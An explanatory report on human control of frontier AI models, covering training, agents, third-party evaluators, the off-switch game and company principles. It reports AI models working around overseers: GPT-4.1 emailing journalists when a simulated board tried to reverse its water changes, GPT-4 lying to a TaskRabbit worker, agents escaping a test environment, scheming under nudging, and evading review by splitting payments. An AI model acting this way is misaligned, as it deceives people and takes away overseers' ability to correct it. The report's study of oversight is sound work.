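# Human control of advanced AI: company principles and third-party evaluation

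## Frontier models, their developers and the outsiders who test them

Human control of an AI system means that people can set what the system does, see what it is doing, and stop or correct it in time. The companies that build the most capable AI systems say that people must keep this control. They increasingly cite third-party evaluations as evidence that people do keep it. In these evaluations, outside research groups, firms and government institutes test the systems or review the companies' own safety work.

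Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time. Newer models soon overtake them. GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, was a frontier model then but is now far behind. Only a handful of companies make frontier models, chiefly OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI in the United States and developers such as DeepSeek and Alibaba in China. How much outsiders can learn about one of these models depends heavily on when they first get access to it.

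### From training to release

A language model begins as a very large set of numbers, called weights, with random values. In the first stage of training, called pre-training, the developer runs an enormous quantity of text through the model and repeatedly adjusts the weights so that the model gets better at predicting the next word. The resulting model can continue almost any passage but does not reliably follow instructions. Even expert testers found GPT-4 hard to use before further training, according to the *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023).

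The second stage is reinforcement learning. The model attempts a task many times, a scoring procedure grades the attempts, and the developer adjusts the weights to make the high-scoring kinds more likely. For GPT-4, the scores represented the preferences of human labelers. Developers have since added tasks that software can grade, such as writing a program that must pass a set of tests. Training strengthens whatever earns a high score, but the score is only a proxy for what the developer wants. For example, a program that contains only the expected answers can pass its tests without solving the problem. Several of the faults that evaluators look for, such as flattering the user or cheating on a task, plausibly start at this stage.

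During training, the developer saves copies of the model, called checkpoints, which can behave quite differently from one another. In 2023, OpenAI described an early version of GPT-4 that followed instructions and had few safeguards, and a launch version that behaved much more safely in most cases. Developers can also train a "helpful-only" version, which answers any request, including harmful ones. Testers use it to find out what a model can do when it doesn't refuse. If a company announces that outsiders have tested "the model", it could mean any of these versions, so it is worth checking which one they tested.

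Months may pass between the end of a model's training and its public release. GPT-4 finished training in August 2022, seven months before its release. Companies now use new models for their own coding and research during this period, a practice called internal deployment. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that some of the most severe risks of losing control arise then. A model might start running on the company's machines without authorization or tamper with the training of its successor. Apollo, which tests models for deception, presents these as possibilities. If these things can happen, testing the finished product comes too late to catch them.

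Developers usually release a model to the public through an app, such as ChatGPT, and through an application programming interface (API), which lets other people's software send requests to the model. They can add filters and extra instructions to either one, so the product may behave with more restraint than the model would without them.

### Agents

A chatbot gives text to a person, who decides what to do with it. An agent is the same kind of model with tools. A surrounding program runs the model's output as a command, feeds the result back to the model and prompts it for the next step. This program can be simple. In 2023 the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit, turned GPT-4 into a rudimentary agent with a loop that let the model run code, reason in writing and delegate tasks to copies of itself.

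An agent working in a loop doesn't pause for a person to check each action. If a chatbot gives bad advice, someone still has to act on it, but an agent that deletes the wrong files has already deleted them by the time anyone reads the log. A company that runs thousands of agents at once can't have a person read every log. Agents also need passwords, code and network access to be of much use, and this may give them access to some of the systems people rely on to monitor them or shut them down.

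*Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise* (Bowman, Srivastava and colleagues, 2025) describes a simulation in which GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model, managed the water supply for part of a city in a severe drought. Luxury hotels were getting over 200 times as much water per person as the slums, and the model changed the distribution. When the fictional board tried to reverse the changes, and a system reset was about to undo them permanently, the model used an ordinary command-line mail program to send the story to journalists.

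The scenario pushed the model towards this. Its instructions mentioned full autonomy, and the testing software had planted a file of press contacts for it to find. The result is therefore poor evidence of how often a model would do this at a real utility. But whatever one thinks of the hotels, the people in charge tried to overrule the model and it worked around them, which a chatbot without tools could not have done. Something similar happened outside a simulation in the summer of 2026, when OpenAI agents escaped a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and data.

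### Who runs the tests

An evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do or tends to do. Red teaming is a type of evaluation in which testers act as attackers and look for ways to make the system fail. Developers publish the results in a system card, which accompanies a new model and describes its abilities, risks and safeguards. A company safety framework is a standing policy in which a developer commits to test for certain severe risks and to act on what it finds.

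Developers do much of this testing themselves, with good reason. They have every checkpoint, know how they trained the model, and can run experiments that need a great deal of computing power. The trouble is that "companies write their own tests and they grade themselves", as Rumman Chowdhury, the head of the nonprofit Humane Intelligence, said at a 2024 workshop reported by Freedom to Tinker.

Hiring outside experts gives a developer knowledge that its staff lack, but only partly reduces the developer's control over the testing. For GPT-4, OpenAI brought in more than 50 specialists, in fields from nuclear risk to law, and contracted outside security experts to test whether the model could find and exploit software flaws. The model could explain some flaws but was bad at exploiting them. OpenAI still chose the experts and the areas to test, and wrote up the results. It acknowledged that its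 selection of experts had probably influenced which risks they probed and how they interpreted them.

A rival company has less reason to judge a model leniently. In June and early July of 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI ran their in-house alignment tests on each other's public models, and both published their results on August 27. Anthropic mainly used an automated auditor, a version of its model Claude that invented scenarios, played the user and the environment, and held long conversations with the model being tested. Another copy of Claude then scored the transcripts. The misuse scores are averages over about 1,000 conversations of 32 turns each and 250 longer ones.

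Bowman and colleagues found no OpenAI or Anthropic model they tested to be "egregiously misaligned". OpenAI's o3, a model trained to reason at length before it answers, did as well as Anthropic's models or better. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 did worse. They gave simulated users detailed help with improvised bombs and attacks on sporting events, and in most cases a simple direct request was enough. Every model except o3 showed some sycophancy, the habit of agreeing with and praising the user, which in the worst cases included encouraging apparent delusions.

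OpenAI (2025) found that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 followed a developer's instructions well when a user tried to talk them out of it. They were worse than OpenAI's own o3 and o4-mini at resisting jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safety training. On tests of factual accuracy, they declined to answer as much as 70% of the time, which reduced false statements but also made them less useful.

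The exchange found real faults, and each company published unflattering results about itself as well as about its competitor. But it was a weak check on either company. Each tester used the public API with some filters relaxed, so it had little more access than a paying customer. Anthropic could not use tests that depend on a model's private reasoning, and it left out o3-pro because its tools weren't compatible with that model. Both companies warned against precise comparisons. Claude also graded Claude models, and although it could rarely identify which model it was scoring, it could still have scored answers like its own more highly. All the models were already on the market, so no finding could have delayed a release.

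Third-party evaluation is testing or review by a body that is neither the developer nor its customer. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes three kinds: independent evaluations, in which outside teams test a model with their own methods; methodology reviews, in which they check the developer's methods and evidence; and probing by subject experts, who try the model on tasks from their own field and fill in a survey about how much it would help a novice. OpenAI used a methodology review for gpt-oss, a model whose weights anyone can download, because few outsiders could have run the large experiments needed to test whether someone could retrain it for biological or cyber attacks. The reviewers checked OpenAI's experiments, and OpenAI changed its procedure in response. It seems a stretch to count expert probing as third-party evaluation, because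 OpenAI poses the question and reports the answer, even though the experts supply the judgment. OpenAI had much the same role when it worked with hired specialists in 2023.

### The evaluators

Outside testing of frontier models for loss of control began when OpenAI gave ARC's evaluation team, ARC Evals, early access to several versions of GPT-4 before its release. The team tested whether the model could copy itself to new machines and gather resources. In the best-known episode, the model messaged a worker on TaskRabbit, a site for hiring people to do odd jobs, to get a CAPTCHA solved, and claimed to have a vision impairment when the worker asked whether it was a robot. ARC found the model ineffective at copying itself and gathering resources. But the team could not fine-tune the model (train it further for the task) and never had the version that OpenAI released, and OpenAI wrote that a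 reliable judgment would need both. Anthropic's *Red teaming and model evaluations* records similar work by ARC on its systems. Access then widened gradually. For o3, in 2025, outside testers got early checkpoints and the final candidates for launch, according to OpenAI's answers in the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses 02* (2025). *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) dates the first assessment by evaluators embedded in a developer to March 2026, and by that November both Anthropic and OpenAI had agreed to have outsiders work inside the company.

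ARC Evals is now METR, short for Model Evaluation and Threat Research. Beth Barnes, who had worked at OpenAI and DeepMind, started the group in 2022, and it announced in September 2023 that it would become an independent nonprofit. It is small for its influence, with about 35 employees according to Business Standard. METR mainly measures what models can do without human help, including how long a task they can complete. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists 15 reports on particular models between March 2023 and September 2026, of which 12 involved the developer. The other three concern DeepSeek and Qwen models, which METR tested without help from the companies. METR has also begun to assess companies. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), the participating developers gave METR access to their most capable internal models and answered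 questions about how they used and monitored AI in-house.

Apollo Research is a private organization that specializes in studying scheming, where a model covertly works against its developers' intentions while appearing to go along with them. Apollo's *Scheming research* summarizes a 2024 study of six frontier models, several of which proved capable of scheming when testers strongly nudged them to pursue a goal. This result does not show how often models scheme without such nudging. Apollo also contributes to system cards and offers a monitoring product called Watcher.

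Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, builds software for analyzing the behavior of agents and investigates AI incidents. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes the lab's current six-week review of how well OpenAI's internal evaluations capture deception, manipulation and reward hacking, which means getting a high score without doing the task as intended. Goodfire works on interpretability, the study of what goes on inside a model as it computes an answer. It will examine OpenAI's models during training and publish findings, but ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* says the work is mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, so Goodfire seems more like a research partner than an inspector.

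Redwood Research, another nonprofit, studies how to keep an AI system from doing serious harm even if its aims turn out to be bad. It joined METR in investigating the Hugging Face attack. Faculty is a British company that built AI systems for businesses and government departments before it became part of Accenture, the consulting firm. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) names Accenture as one of its evaluators, alongside METR and SecureBio, which specializes in biological risks.

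Governments also have evaluators. The UK AI Security Institute is part of the British government's science and technology department, and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), is part of the Department of Commerce. Both were originally called "AI Safety Institutes", and OpenAI listed them under that name among its outside testers in 2025. They have government backing and, in principle, access to secrets about weapons and cyberattacks that a nonprofit would never see. In January 2026, though, *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) reported that only a few developers took part in evaluations, voluntarily, and that evaluators still depended on their goodwill. Ten months later, *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) found that outside evaluations still typically happened when a company opted in, or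 when it commissioned and paid for them.

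## What it means for an AI system to remain under human control

Human control of an AI system depends on several conditions, and an evaluator who finds that one of them holds has learned little about the rest. For example, a company can have an engineer ready to shut a system down and still have little control over it, because the engineer may not understand what the system is doing or may need a manager's permission that comes too late.

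### Four conditions at four levels

1. People can set the system's goals and limits, and can change them later.
2. People can see what the system does and understand it well enough to judge it.
3. People can stop or correct the system in time, and it does not resist.
4. An identifiable person has the authority to do all this and answers for the result.

People can easily have some of these without the others. In the simulated drought, the fictional board had given GPT-4.1 its job and knew what the model had done with the water, but when the board tried to reverse the changes, the model went to the press. An operator can also have a working switch but no idea when to use it. *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) describes this job with a phrase from the debate on military robots: "merely pushing a button in a reflex when a light goes on".

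The conditions require different things depending on what people are trying to control. The table applies them to a single action, a deployed system, the building of successor models, and society as a whole.

| Level | Setting goals and limits | Seeing and understanding | Stopping and correcting | Answering for the result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One action | A user approves or refuses a command | The user knows what the command will do | The command waits for the user's answer | The user |
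| A deployed system | The operator sets tasks, permissions and budgets | Staff read logs and alerts | Staff can cut off passwords, network access and power | A named manager |
| Building a successor | Researchers choose what to train the next model to do | Researchers can follow the code, data and experiments that AI produces | Researchers can halt training or go back to an earlier checkpoint | The executives who approved the training |
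| Society | Voters and legislatures make the rules | The public knows where AI is making decisions | Governments can restrict or withdraw a system | Officials and companies, before voters and courts |

Control at one level doesn't guarantee control at another. A user might approve 500 commands that each copy one harmless page of a customer database, without noticing that the agent now has all of it. Conversely, an operator who reads none of the commands can still cut off every agent's network access at once.

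Timing is the main difficulty with successor models. If an AI system writes a bad line of training code, the fault may only show up months later in the behavior of the next model, which may by then be writing training code itself. The Decoder's *OpenAI says entirely automating everything is not the future we want* reports that OpenAI expects AI systems, working with its researchers, to do a significant fraction of its research by March 2028. The company's leaders see "deciding what is worth doing" as a key long-term role for people. That would leave people in charge of the goals, but it's hard to decide what is worth doing next without understanding what the last experiment found, and the findings get harder to understand as AI systems do more of the research.

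People can lose control of an economy even if every company in it can switch off its AI systems. OpenAI's *The Silent Consensus*, a lecture that gives its author's own views and not the company's, describes a hypothetical business whose AI systems do the research, negotiate the contracts and allocate the capital. If they do all of this better than people with AI assistants can, human managers only slow the business down, and its owners have a strong incentive to hand control to the AI systems. Any one firm could still switch its systems off, but it would then lose to the firms that hadn't. The scenario fails if people keep adding something that customers will pay for, but it shows why a check on one model, or even on one company, can't settle whether society is in control.

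### In the loop, on the loop and out of it

Engineers have long described oversight by the person's role in the machine's cycle of operation. *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (2025) sets out the usual terms. A human in the loop takes an active part in each cycle, for example by approving an action before the system carries it out. A human on the loop supervises and intervenes only when necessary. When the human is out of the loop, the system runs without direct human input. A human in command decides at a high level what the system does and leaves the operation to it.

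Adding a human reviewer does not always keep an AI system under effective human control, because the system may act faster than the reviewer can check. Suppose an agent takes 1,000 actions an hour and a reviewer needs one minute to check each one. The reviewer can check 60 of them, or 6%. If one action in that hour is harmful and the reviewer picks actions at random, there is a 94% chance of missing it. Even with ten harmful actions, the chance of seeing at least one is only about 46%, and the agent will have carried it out before the reviewer sees it.

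The operator could instead require approval for every action. The agent would then manage 60 actions an hour, a 94% loss of speed. Keeping the full speed would take 17 reviewers for this one agent, and nearly 17,000 for a thousand agents. No business will do this if a competitor doesn't, so businesses are under constant pressure to move people from approving actions to watching logs.

A better approach is to require approval only for actions that are hard to undo. Perhaps 990 of the 1,000 are easy to undo, such as edits to a draft, and ten are not, such as payments or the deletion of a backup. The reviewer then has six minutes for each of those ten. The European Commission's scientific and ethics advisers recommended something similar for whole deployments on November 16, 2026. The Ethics Advice Mechanism's *The next phase of artificial intelligence* proposes that lower-risk uses may move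 faster, while highly autonomous or hard-to-reverse ones need stronger testing and human oversight.

But at this speed, software will have to pick out the ten actions. If it misses one irreversible action in ten, one an hour goes through without a person seeing it. The agent may also learn to split a large payment into small ones that don't trigger a review. The operator depends on the software more than on the reviewer, so any test of whether people control the agent has to cover the software too.

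### Meaningful human control

The phrase "meaningful human control" comes from the debate on autonomous weapons, which, once launched, choose and attack targets without further human intervention. Campaigners demanded that people, rather than computers, stay in control of decisions about lethal force and therefore remain morally responsible for them. Many governments liked the principle, but as Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven point out, policymakers and engineers had no detailed theory of what it meant, so nobody could say which laws or designs would satisfy it.

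Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven base their own theory on an idea from the philosophy of free will. According to the philosophers Fischer and Ravizza, people are responsible for an action if the process that led to it responds to reasons and is truly their own. Someone who acts under a phobia or a potent drug fails the first requirement, and someone who acts after brainwashing fails the second. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven treat the machine as part of the process by which people act and arrive at two conditions that a system must meet to be under meaningful human control.

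They call one of these tracking. The system must respond to the relevant moral reasons of the relevant people, and to the facts that bear on those reasons. This requirement covers what the system would do in different circumstances as well as what it has done. They illustrate it with an image classifier that learned to tell wolves from huskies and made no mistakes on new pictures. The classifier had learned to detect snow, because most of the wolf photographs had snow in the background. It would have labelled a husky in the snow as a wolf. An evaluator who tested it only on more photographs of the usual kind would have missed this fault, because finding it requires changing the background while keeping the animal the same.

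The other condition, tracing, requires that at least one person who designs, deploys or uses the system be in a position to understand what it can do, what effects it may have, and that others may legitimately hold them responsible. This responsibility can rest on a decision made well before the event. A drunk driver may be unable to avoid a crash when it happens, but we trace the crash back to the decision to drink.

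The same person has to meet both parts of the tracing condition. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe programmers who know a weapon's limits but assume that commanders are responsible for its use, and commanders who accept that responsibility but overestimate what the weapon can do. Although nobody means any harm, the weapon is outside meaningful human control. This creates a responsibility gap, which *Reasons for Meaningful Human Control* (Veluwenkamp, 2022) defines as a situation in which no moral agent is responsible. The same gap could easily arise at an AI company if its researchers knew that a model cheated on tests but the executives who approved its release did not.

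The theory implies that control doesn't always require a person operating the system. Commanders might keep control of a weapon by deploying it only where they have good reason to expect it to behave as they intend. Engineers can keep control of a self-driving car that can't cope with cyclists by giving it a separate lane. Similarly, a sealed test environment limits what an AI agent can reach, so nobody has to watch every step. This works only if the seal holds, and the seal on an OpenAI test environment failed in July 2026.

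Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven doubt that existing military procedures are enough. Before using such a weapon, a general would have to consider its accuracy, whether it could obey the laws of war in the place where it would be used, how quickly the staff could deactivate it and whether the enemy could tamper with its software. A general could be responsible for all this under the rules and still be unable to do it.

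The theory's weak point is the word "relevant" in its definition of tracking. The definition doesn't specify whose reasons count or how reliably a system must respond to them. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven admit that people who accept the definition could still disagree about whether a given system satisfies it. The definition therefore gives an evaluator a good list of things to ask about, but no standard for deciding whether a system passes.

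### What lawmakers ask of the person in the loop

Article 14 of the EU AI Act, the European Union's main law on AI, covers human oversight of high-risk systems. According to the summary in *Human rights in the loop* (Crick, 2026), the people who oversee such a system should be aware of its limitations and of automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output too readily. Where appropriate, they should also be able to disregard, override or stop the system's output. This is more demanding than requiring a person to be present, because it concerns what the person knows and can do.

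Even so, there is reason to doubt that people can do the job. Crick, a scientific adviser to the British government who was writing in a personal capacity, cites Green's 2022 review of 41 policies that prescribe human oversight of government algorithms. Green argued that these policies often assume people can perform oversight that the evidence suggests they can't perform reliably. If so, the policies may do harm by reassuring the public about flawed systems. Crootof and colleagues, whom Crick also cites, found that people in automated processes have different jobs, such as correcting mistakes, slowing the process down, or being accountable for the outcome. If a company hires someone only to be accountable, it doesn't improve its control of the system.

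In September 2026, a committee of the UK Parliament wrote that "the mere presence of a 'human in the loop' is not enough" to count as meaningful human involvement in automated decisions about individuals, such as whether someone qualifies for a benefit. According to Legal Cheek's *MPs call for new AI law to protect human rights* (2026), the committee's reason was that the person may lack the information or the independence to scrutinize what the system has produced. For example, an official who sees the word "reject" on a screen, doesn't know what data led to it and has to explain every disagreement to a supervisor will probably agree with the machine nearly every time.

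Crick adds that the reviewer needs permission to act on independent judgment and the practical power to do so in the time available. He argues that, from an engineer's point of view, control is a property of the whole arrangement of people, rules and machines, of which an override button is only one part.

The UK Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights also objected, in *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks*, that British laws apply to AI mainly when it is deployed, which leaves responsibility with a system's users rather than its designers. In terms of tracing, this puts the duty on the people least able to understand the system. Not everyone thinks Britain needs a new law for such problems. According to Mondaq's *Joint Committee On Human Rights Publishes Report On The Regulation Of AI*, the Information Commissioner's Office, which enforces data protection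 law, told the committee that the challenges to privacy were complex but not "insurmountable under the current legislation".

### Corrigibility and the off-switch game

So far, the obstacles to stopping a system have been human limits, such as too little time or information. The system might also resist. Researchers call a system corrigible if it lets people correct it or switch it off.

A machine can resist being switched off even without a survival instinct. If its only goal is to fetch coffee, it has an incentive to disable its off switch, because it can't fetch coffee while it is off. Earlier work by Soares and colleagues found that adjusting the machine's goal to remove this incentive makes it, at best, indifferent between disabling its switch and switching itself off.

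Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, took a different approach. In their model, the machine's goal is to do what is best for a person, but it is uncertain what that is. The machine is considering some action. Let u be the value of that action to the person, with 0 as the value of switching the machine off. The machine knows only how probable the different values of u are. It has three options:

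- It can act without asking, which is worth E[u], the average value of u.
- It can switch itself off, which is worth 0.
- It can announce the action and wait. The person, who knows u, lets it go ahead if u is positive and presses the switch if u is negative. This is worth E[max(u, 0)].

If the machine decides alone, it can get at most max(E[u], 0), the better of the first two options. Deferring to the person is never worse, because max(u, 0) is at least as large as both u and 0 for every value of u, so its average is at least as large as the average of either.

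Suppose that u is +10 with probability 0.6 and −20 with probability 0.4. Acting is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 20 = −2 on average. Switching off is worth 0. Deferring is worth 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6, because the person allows the good action and blocks the bad one. The machine does best to leave the switch alone because the person's decision reflects information that the machine lacks.

Waiting benefits the machine because the person's choice depends on u. If lightning switched the machine off half the time instead, waiting would be worth half of −2, or −1, which is worse than switching off. A random interruption carries no information about u, so the machine gains nothing by allowing it.

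The result depends on the machine being uncertain and the person choosing well. To show how these two assumptions interact, the next table keeps the values +10 and −20, varies the machine's confidence that the action is good, and lists how often the person can choose wrongly before deferring stops being the best option.

| Probability that the action is good | Value of acting alone | Value of deferring to a faultless person | Error rate at which deferring stops paying |
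|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | −2 | 6 | 43% |
| 95% | 8.5 | 9.5 | about 10% |
| 100% | 10 | 10 | any error at all |

A machine that is 60% certain defers even to a very poor judge, and switches itself off if the judge is any worse. At 95%, it bypasses the person once their error rate is just over 10%. A fully certain machine defers only to a person who never errs, because the person's decision gives it no new information.

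Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use a more forgiving kind of error, in which the person mostly goes wrong when little is at stake. If the machine's belief about u follows a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ², the advantage of deferring is

Δ = σ² E[π′(u)] − |μ| Pr(C).

Here π(u) is the probability that the person lets the action proceed, and π′(u) is how quickly that probability rises as the action gets better. C is the event that the person overrules the machine's best guess. The first term grows with the machine's uncertainty and with the person's ability to tell good actions from bad ones. The second is the value lost when the person overrules a well-founded guess. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) later described the original paper's assumptions about belief and human error as typically unrealistic. It covered any pattern of both and showed that the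 machine's choice depends on just five statistics.

A machine should sometimes overrule a person. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool with no adult on board. The car has good information about what it is supposed to do and the toddler has no idea, so it would be irresponsible to give the child an off switch.

If developers make a machine more uncertain than the evidence justifies, it becomes less useful, and the loss grows with the number of actions it has to choose from. The model also covers only a single decision in which the person is the only source of information. If the machine could learn about u in some other way, it might disable the switch, find out, and then decide for itself.

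A bigger difference between the game and today's frontier models is that the machine in the game has the person's good as its goal from the outset, while a model trained on imperfect scores may not. The theorem explains why a well-designed machine could have a reason to accept correction, but someone has to test a particular model to find out whether it does.

### Whether an aligned system could still escape control

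OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, from November 2026, claims that a model vastly beyond human understanding might not be under control, even if it pursued exactly what people intended.

A government might ask such a system for an economic plan and be unable to tell whether the plan is good. The ministers are free to reject it, but they would be guessing, and the last 50 plans worked out well, so they approve it. After a while they approve everything. The system hasn't deceived anyone or resisted anything, and the switch still works, but the ministers have stopped governing. In Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's terms, the system tracks human reasons, but tracing fails because nobody can understand the system's effects.

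One reply is that people control plenty of things they don't understand. A pilot can't vouch for every part of the aircraft and relies on engineers, inspectors and mechanics. I think this defeats the strongest form of the argument, which would require someone to follow every computation. Tracing requires much less. But somebody understands each part of the aircraft, and the pilot's trust depends on that. There might be no such person for a system far more capable than any human. The argument is therefore weak for work that experts can check more easily than they can produce, such as many mathematical proofs. It is much stronger for an economic plan, which nobody can check without waiting years for the results.

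Another reply is that an aligned system would choose to keep people in charge, as the machine in the off-switch game does. But as a system gets more capable, it may become more certain about what is good for people, and their decisions will look worse compared with its own. Both changes weaken its reason to defer. Eventually, a system that cares only about how things turn out for people would do better by ignoring them.

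People care about making their own decisions as well as about how things turn out, and a fully aligned system would take this into account. The game can include this as a penalty for bypassing the person. In the example with 95% confidence, acting alone was worth 8.5. A penalty of 5 lowers that to 3.5, and deferring then remains the best choice until the person errs about 57% of the time. Such a system would have a reason to leave the switch alone even when it was nearly sure that the person was wrong.

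This seems to me a good answer to the worry about resistance, but it doesn't help the ministers, who can stop the plan whenever they like and still don't know whether they should. They also need some way to tell that the system is aligned, and if they can't follow its work, they have little evidence except its track record. This is one reason for the interest in monitorability, which is how well a developer can tell what a model is doing and why. Even an aligned system would still need the switch because, as Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out, a machine that knew a person's preferences exactly could lack some fact that the person has, and choose a course that the person knows to be disastrous.

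### Whose control

"Human control" can mean control by humanity as a whole or by a few company executives. The theory of meaningful human control doesn't rule out the latter. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven consider a commander who knows that a weapon can't comply with the laws of war and uses it for an unlawful attack anyway. They conclude that the weapon is under meaningful human control, because it does what the commander wants and the commander is clearly to blame. They regard control as necessary but not sufficient for a system to be good. By the same reasoning, a model would be under human control if it obeyed executives who used it to enrich themselves at everyone else's expense.

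OpenAI's *Built for broad benefit* calls for systems that are "subject to human control" and opposes the concentration of power among a few companies, governments or individuals. The company's chief executive, Sam Altman, gave a similar warning to the UN Security Council in September 2026, according to The Tribune's *Human control must set limits on superintelligence, says OpenAIs Sam Altman*. These statements are welcome, but OpenAI would be one of those few companies, and a statement of intent doesn't give anyone outside the company a way to overrule it.

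Corrigibility makes this problem worse, because a system that never resists correction won't resist a tyrant's corrections either. Rulers have always needed soldiers, clerks and engineers, who could refuse, and obedient agents could take over much of their work. Models could also refuse bad orders, but that is different from working around the people in charge. GPT-4.1 may deserve some sympathy for trying to get water to the slums, but it worked around the board. If it had declined to restore the hotels' supply and told the board so, the board could have found someone else to do it or shut the model down. A model that refuses openly is still under control, so developers can want models that refuse wicked orders and still accept shutdown.

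People have often been able to take power back from other people, so a defender of concentrated control might argue that it is at least better than no human control. It is less clear that people could still take power back if those who held it no longer needed anyone's cooperation.

An alternative is to spread the technology as widely as possible so that nobody can dominate. Wide access protects people against the company but exposes them to each other. OpenAI's *Introducing AI Futures* points out that a world in which any malicious individual can easily harm thousands or millions of people hasn't struck the right balance of power either. The tradeoff depends on what the models can do. It looks quite favorable for a model that helps people write letters, and much less favorable for one that can break into hospitals' computers.

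The most promising answer is to divide authority over the model, so that the company directs it, a public body can block its release, and the people it affects can challenge what it does to them. The Joint Committee on Human Rights recommended a similar arrangement. Mondaq reports that the committee wants an independent regulator that could test AI systems, forbid their launch, order their withdrawal and provide remedies in individual cases. It also wants a ban on developing very powerful systems that may be able to evade human control. Crick stresses that the people affected need to know that AI played a part in a decision, understand enough to dispute it, and have somewhere effective to take the dispute.

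A regulator can be captured or make bad decisions, but it at least answers to someone other than the company's owners. This is still only a proposal. Privacy International's *PI seeks to inform inquiry of UK Joint Committee on Human Rights* notes that the government's deadline to respond has passed without any commitments. Under British law, regulators still have no power to prevent the release of a model they consider too dangerous, so that decision stays with the company that built it.

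## How AI companies state the principle of human control

Where the law lets a developer decide whether to release a model, the public depends heavily on the developer's promises. Between September 2025 and December 2026, the leading developers made many promises about human control. Some limit how capable a system may become or how fast the company may build the next one. Others describe how a model should respond to correction or who is responsible for what it does.

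Some of these promises are easier to check than others. If a company promises to wait 14 days before using a new model for some purpose, its logs can show whether it waited, but proving that a company has failed to serve humanity is much harder.

### Limits on what a system may become

In April 2026, OpenAI's stated principles were democratization, empowerment, universal prosperity, resilience and adaptability (Altman, 2026, *Our principles*). Human control of AI systems was not among them. Altman wrote about control mainly as a question of who would hold power over superintelligence (AI far more capable than people). He didn't want a handful of companies to hold that power, and he wanted democratic processes to settle the key decisions about AI.

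Under the principle of resilience, Altman expected that OpenAI would sometimes need to work with governments and other developers to solve serious safety problems "before proceeding further with our work". This is closer to a forecast than a promise, because he didn't say which problems would stop the work or who would judge them solved. Under adaptability, he reserved the right to change the principles and promised to be open about when, how and why. He could already imagine OpenAI sometimes trading some empowerment for more resilience.

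In June, Altman and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, made human control an explicit requirement in OpenAI's *Built for broad benefit*. They wrote that the company's planned automated AI researcher should remain "steerable, accountable, and connected to people". They also wanted an international organization that would make it possible to slow frontier development when necessary. But they offered no test of whether a system is steerable, so it is unclear whether an automated researcher would qualify if it dropped any experiment on request but chose the next hundred without anyone's approval.

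By November, Altman was writing about control as a limit on progress itself. People should not cede control of the future to superintelligence, he wrote on X, and this requirement "should ultimately constrain AI progress", as The Tribune reported. On November 30, he and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed two principles for standards that all developers would share. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, they called for:

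1. limits on how smart superintelligence becomes relative to people, which can loosen as safety techniques improve and human capabilities grow;
2. proof of sufficient safeguards before a developer goes beyond each of a series of capability thresholds.

They would measure capability partly by perplexity, a score for how well a model predicts text, and would make monitorability the main test at the first threshold.

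A developer with good enough safeguards can always satisfy the second principle, but the limit on intelligence could stop a developer even if its model were perfectly aligned. The limit is meant for systems that people can't understand, like the economic planner whose ministers could only guess whether its plans were good. NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026) reproduces a post on X in which Altman, whose company sells AI, admitted that the proposal was "not a natural position for me to be excited about".

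Altman and Brockman don't say whether the human capabilities implied by "relative to people" include what people can do with AI assistance. If they do, every better model raises the limit that is supposed to restrain it. If they don't, human capabilities will hardly change from year to year, and the limit will loosen mainly because developers have become more confident in their safety techniques, so the first principle adds little to the second.

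OpenAI's earlier *Governance of superintelligence* (2023) was more specific about enforcement. It proposed an international authority modeled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites. For any project above a certain capability, the authority could inspect systems, require audits, test for compliance with safety standards and restrict deployment. OpenAI also suggested that developers might agree to limit how much frontier capability grows each year.

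A cap on capability growth differs from a limit set relative to human ability. Suppose the best model scores 100 on some index of capability. A cap of ten points a year would still let a developer reach 150 in five years, while a limit of 120 would stop every developer there until somebody raised it. The 2026 proposal is therefore potentially much stricter than the 2023 one, but it has no inspector.

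Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, pointed out that the essay doesn't say where the first limit should be, who would check that developers obeyed it, or what would happen to those that didn't. The essay also gives no timetable for agreeing on these points. Business Standard adds that there is no agreed measure of how far an AI system can exceed human capabilities before it should be restricted.

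Altman had conceded much of this on the day the essay came out. "This is a high-level idea, and the details will matter a lot", he wrote in the same post on X. That is a reasonable defense of a first proposal, especially since no company can set a shared limit alone. But OpenAI could have named a provisional limit for its own models, or said what it would do if its competitors refused to join. Altman and Brockman wrote that they would rather never build superintelligence than give up humanity's control over its future. That is a very strong commitment, but without a limit, nobody can tell when OpenAI would have to honor it.

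Microsoft's approach is to restrict the kind of system it builds. In *Towards Humanist Superintelligence*, published in November 2025, Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft AI, called for very capable systems that work on particular human problems within set limits, and rejected the pursuit of an unbounded, highly autonomous system. For example, a system could be better than any doctor at diagnosing disease without being able to run a company or choose its own goals.

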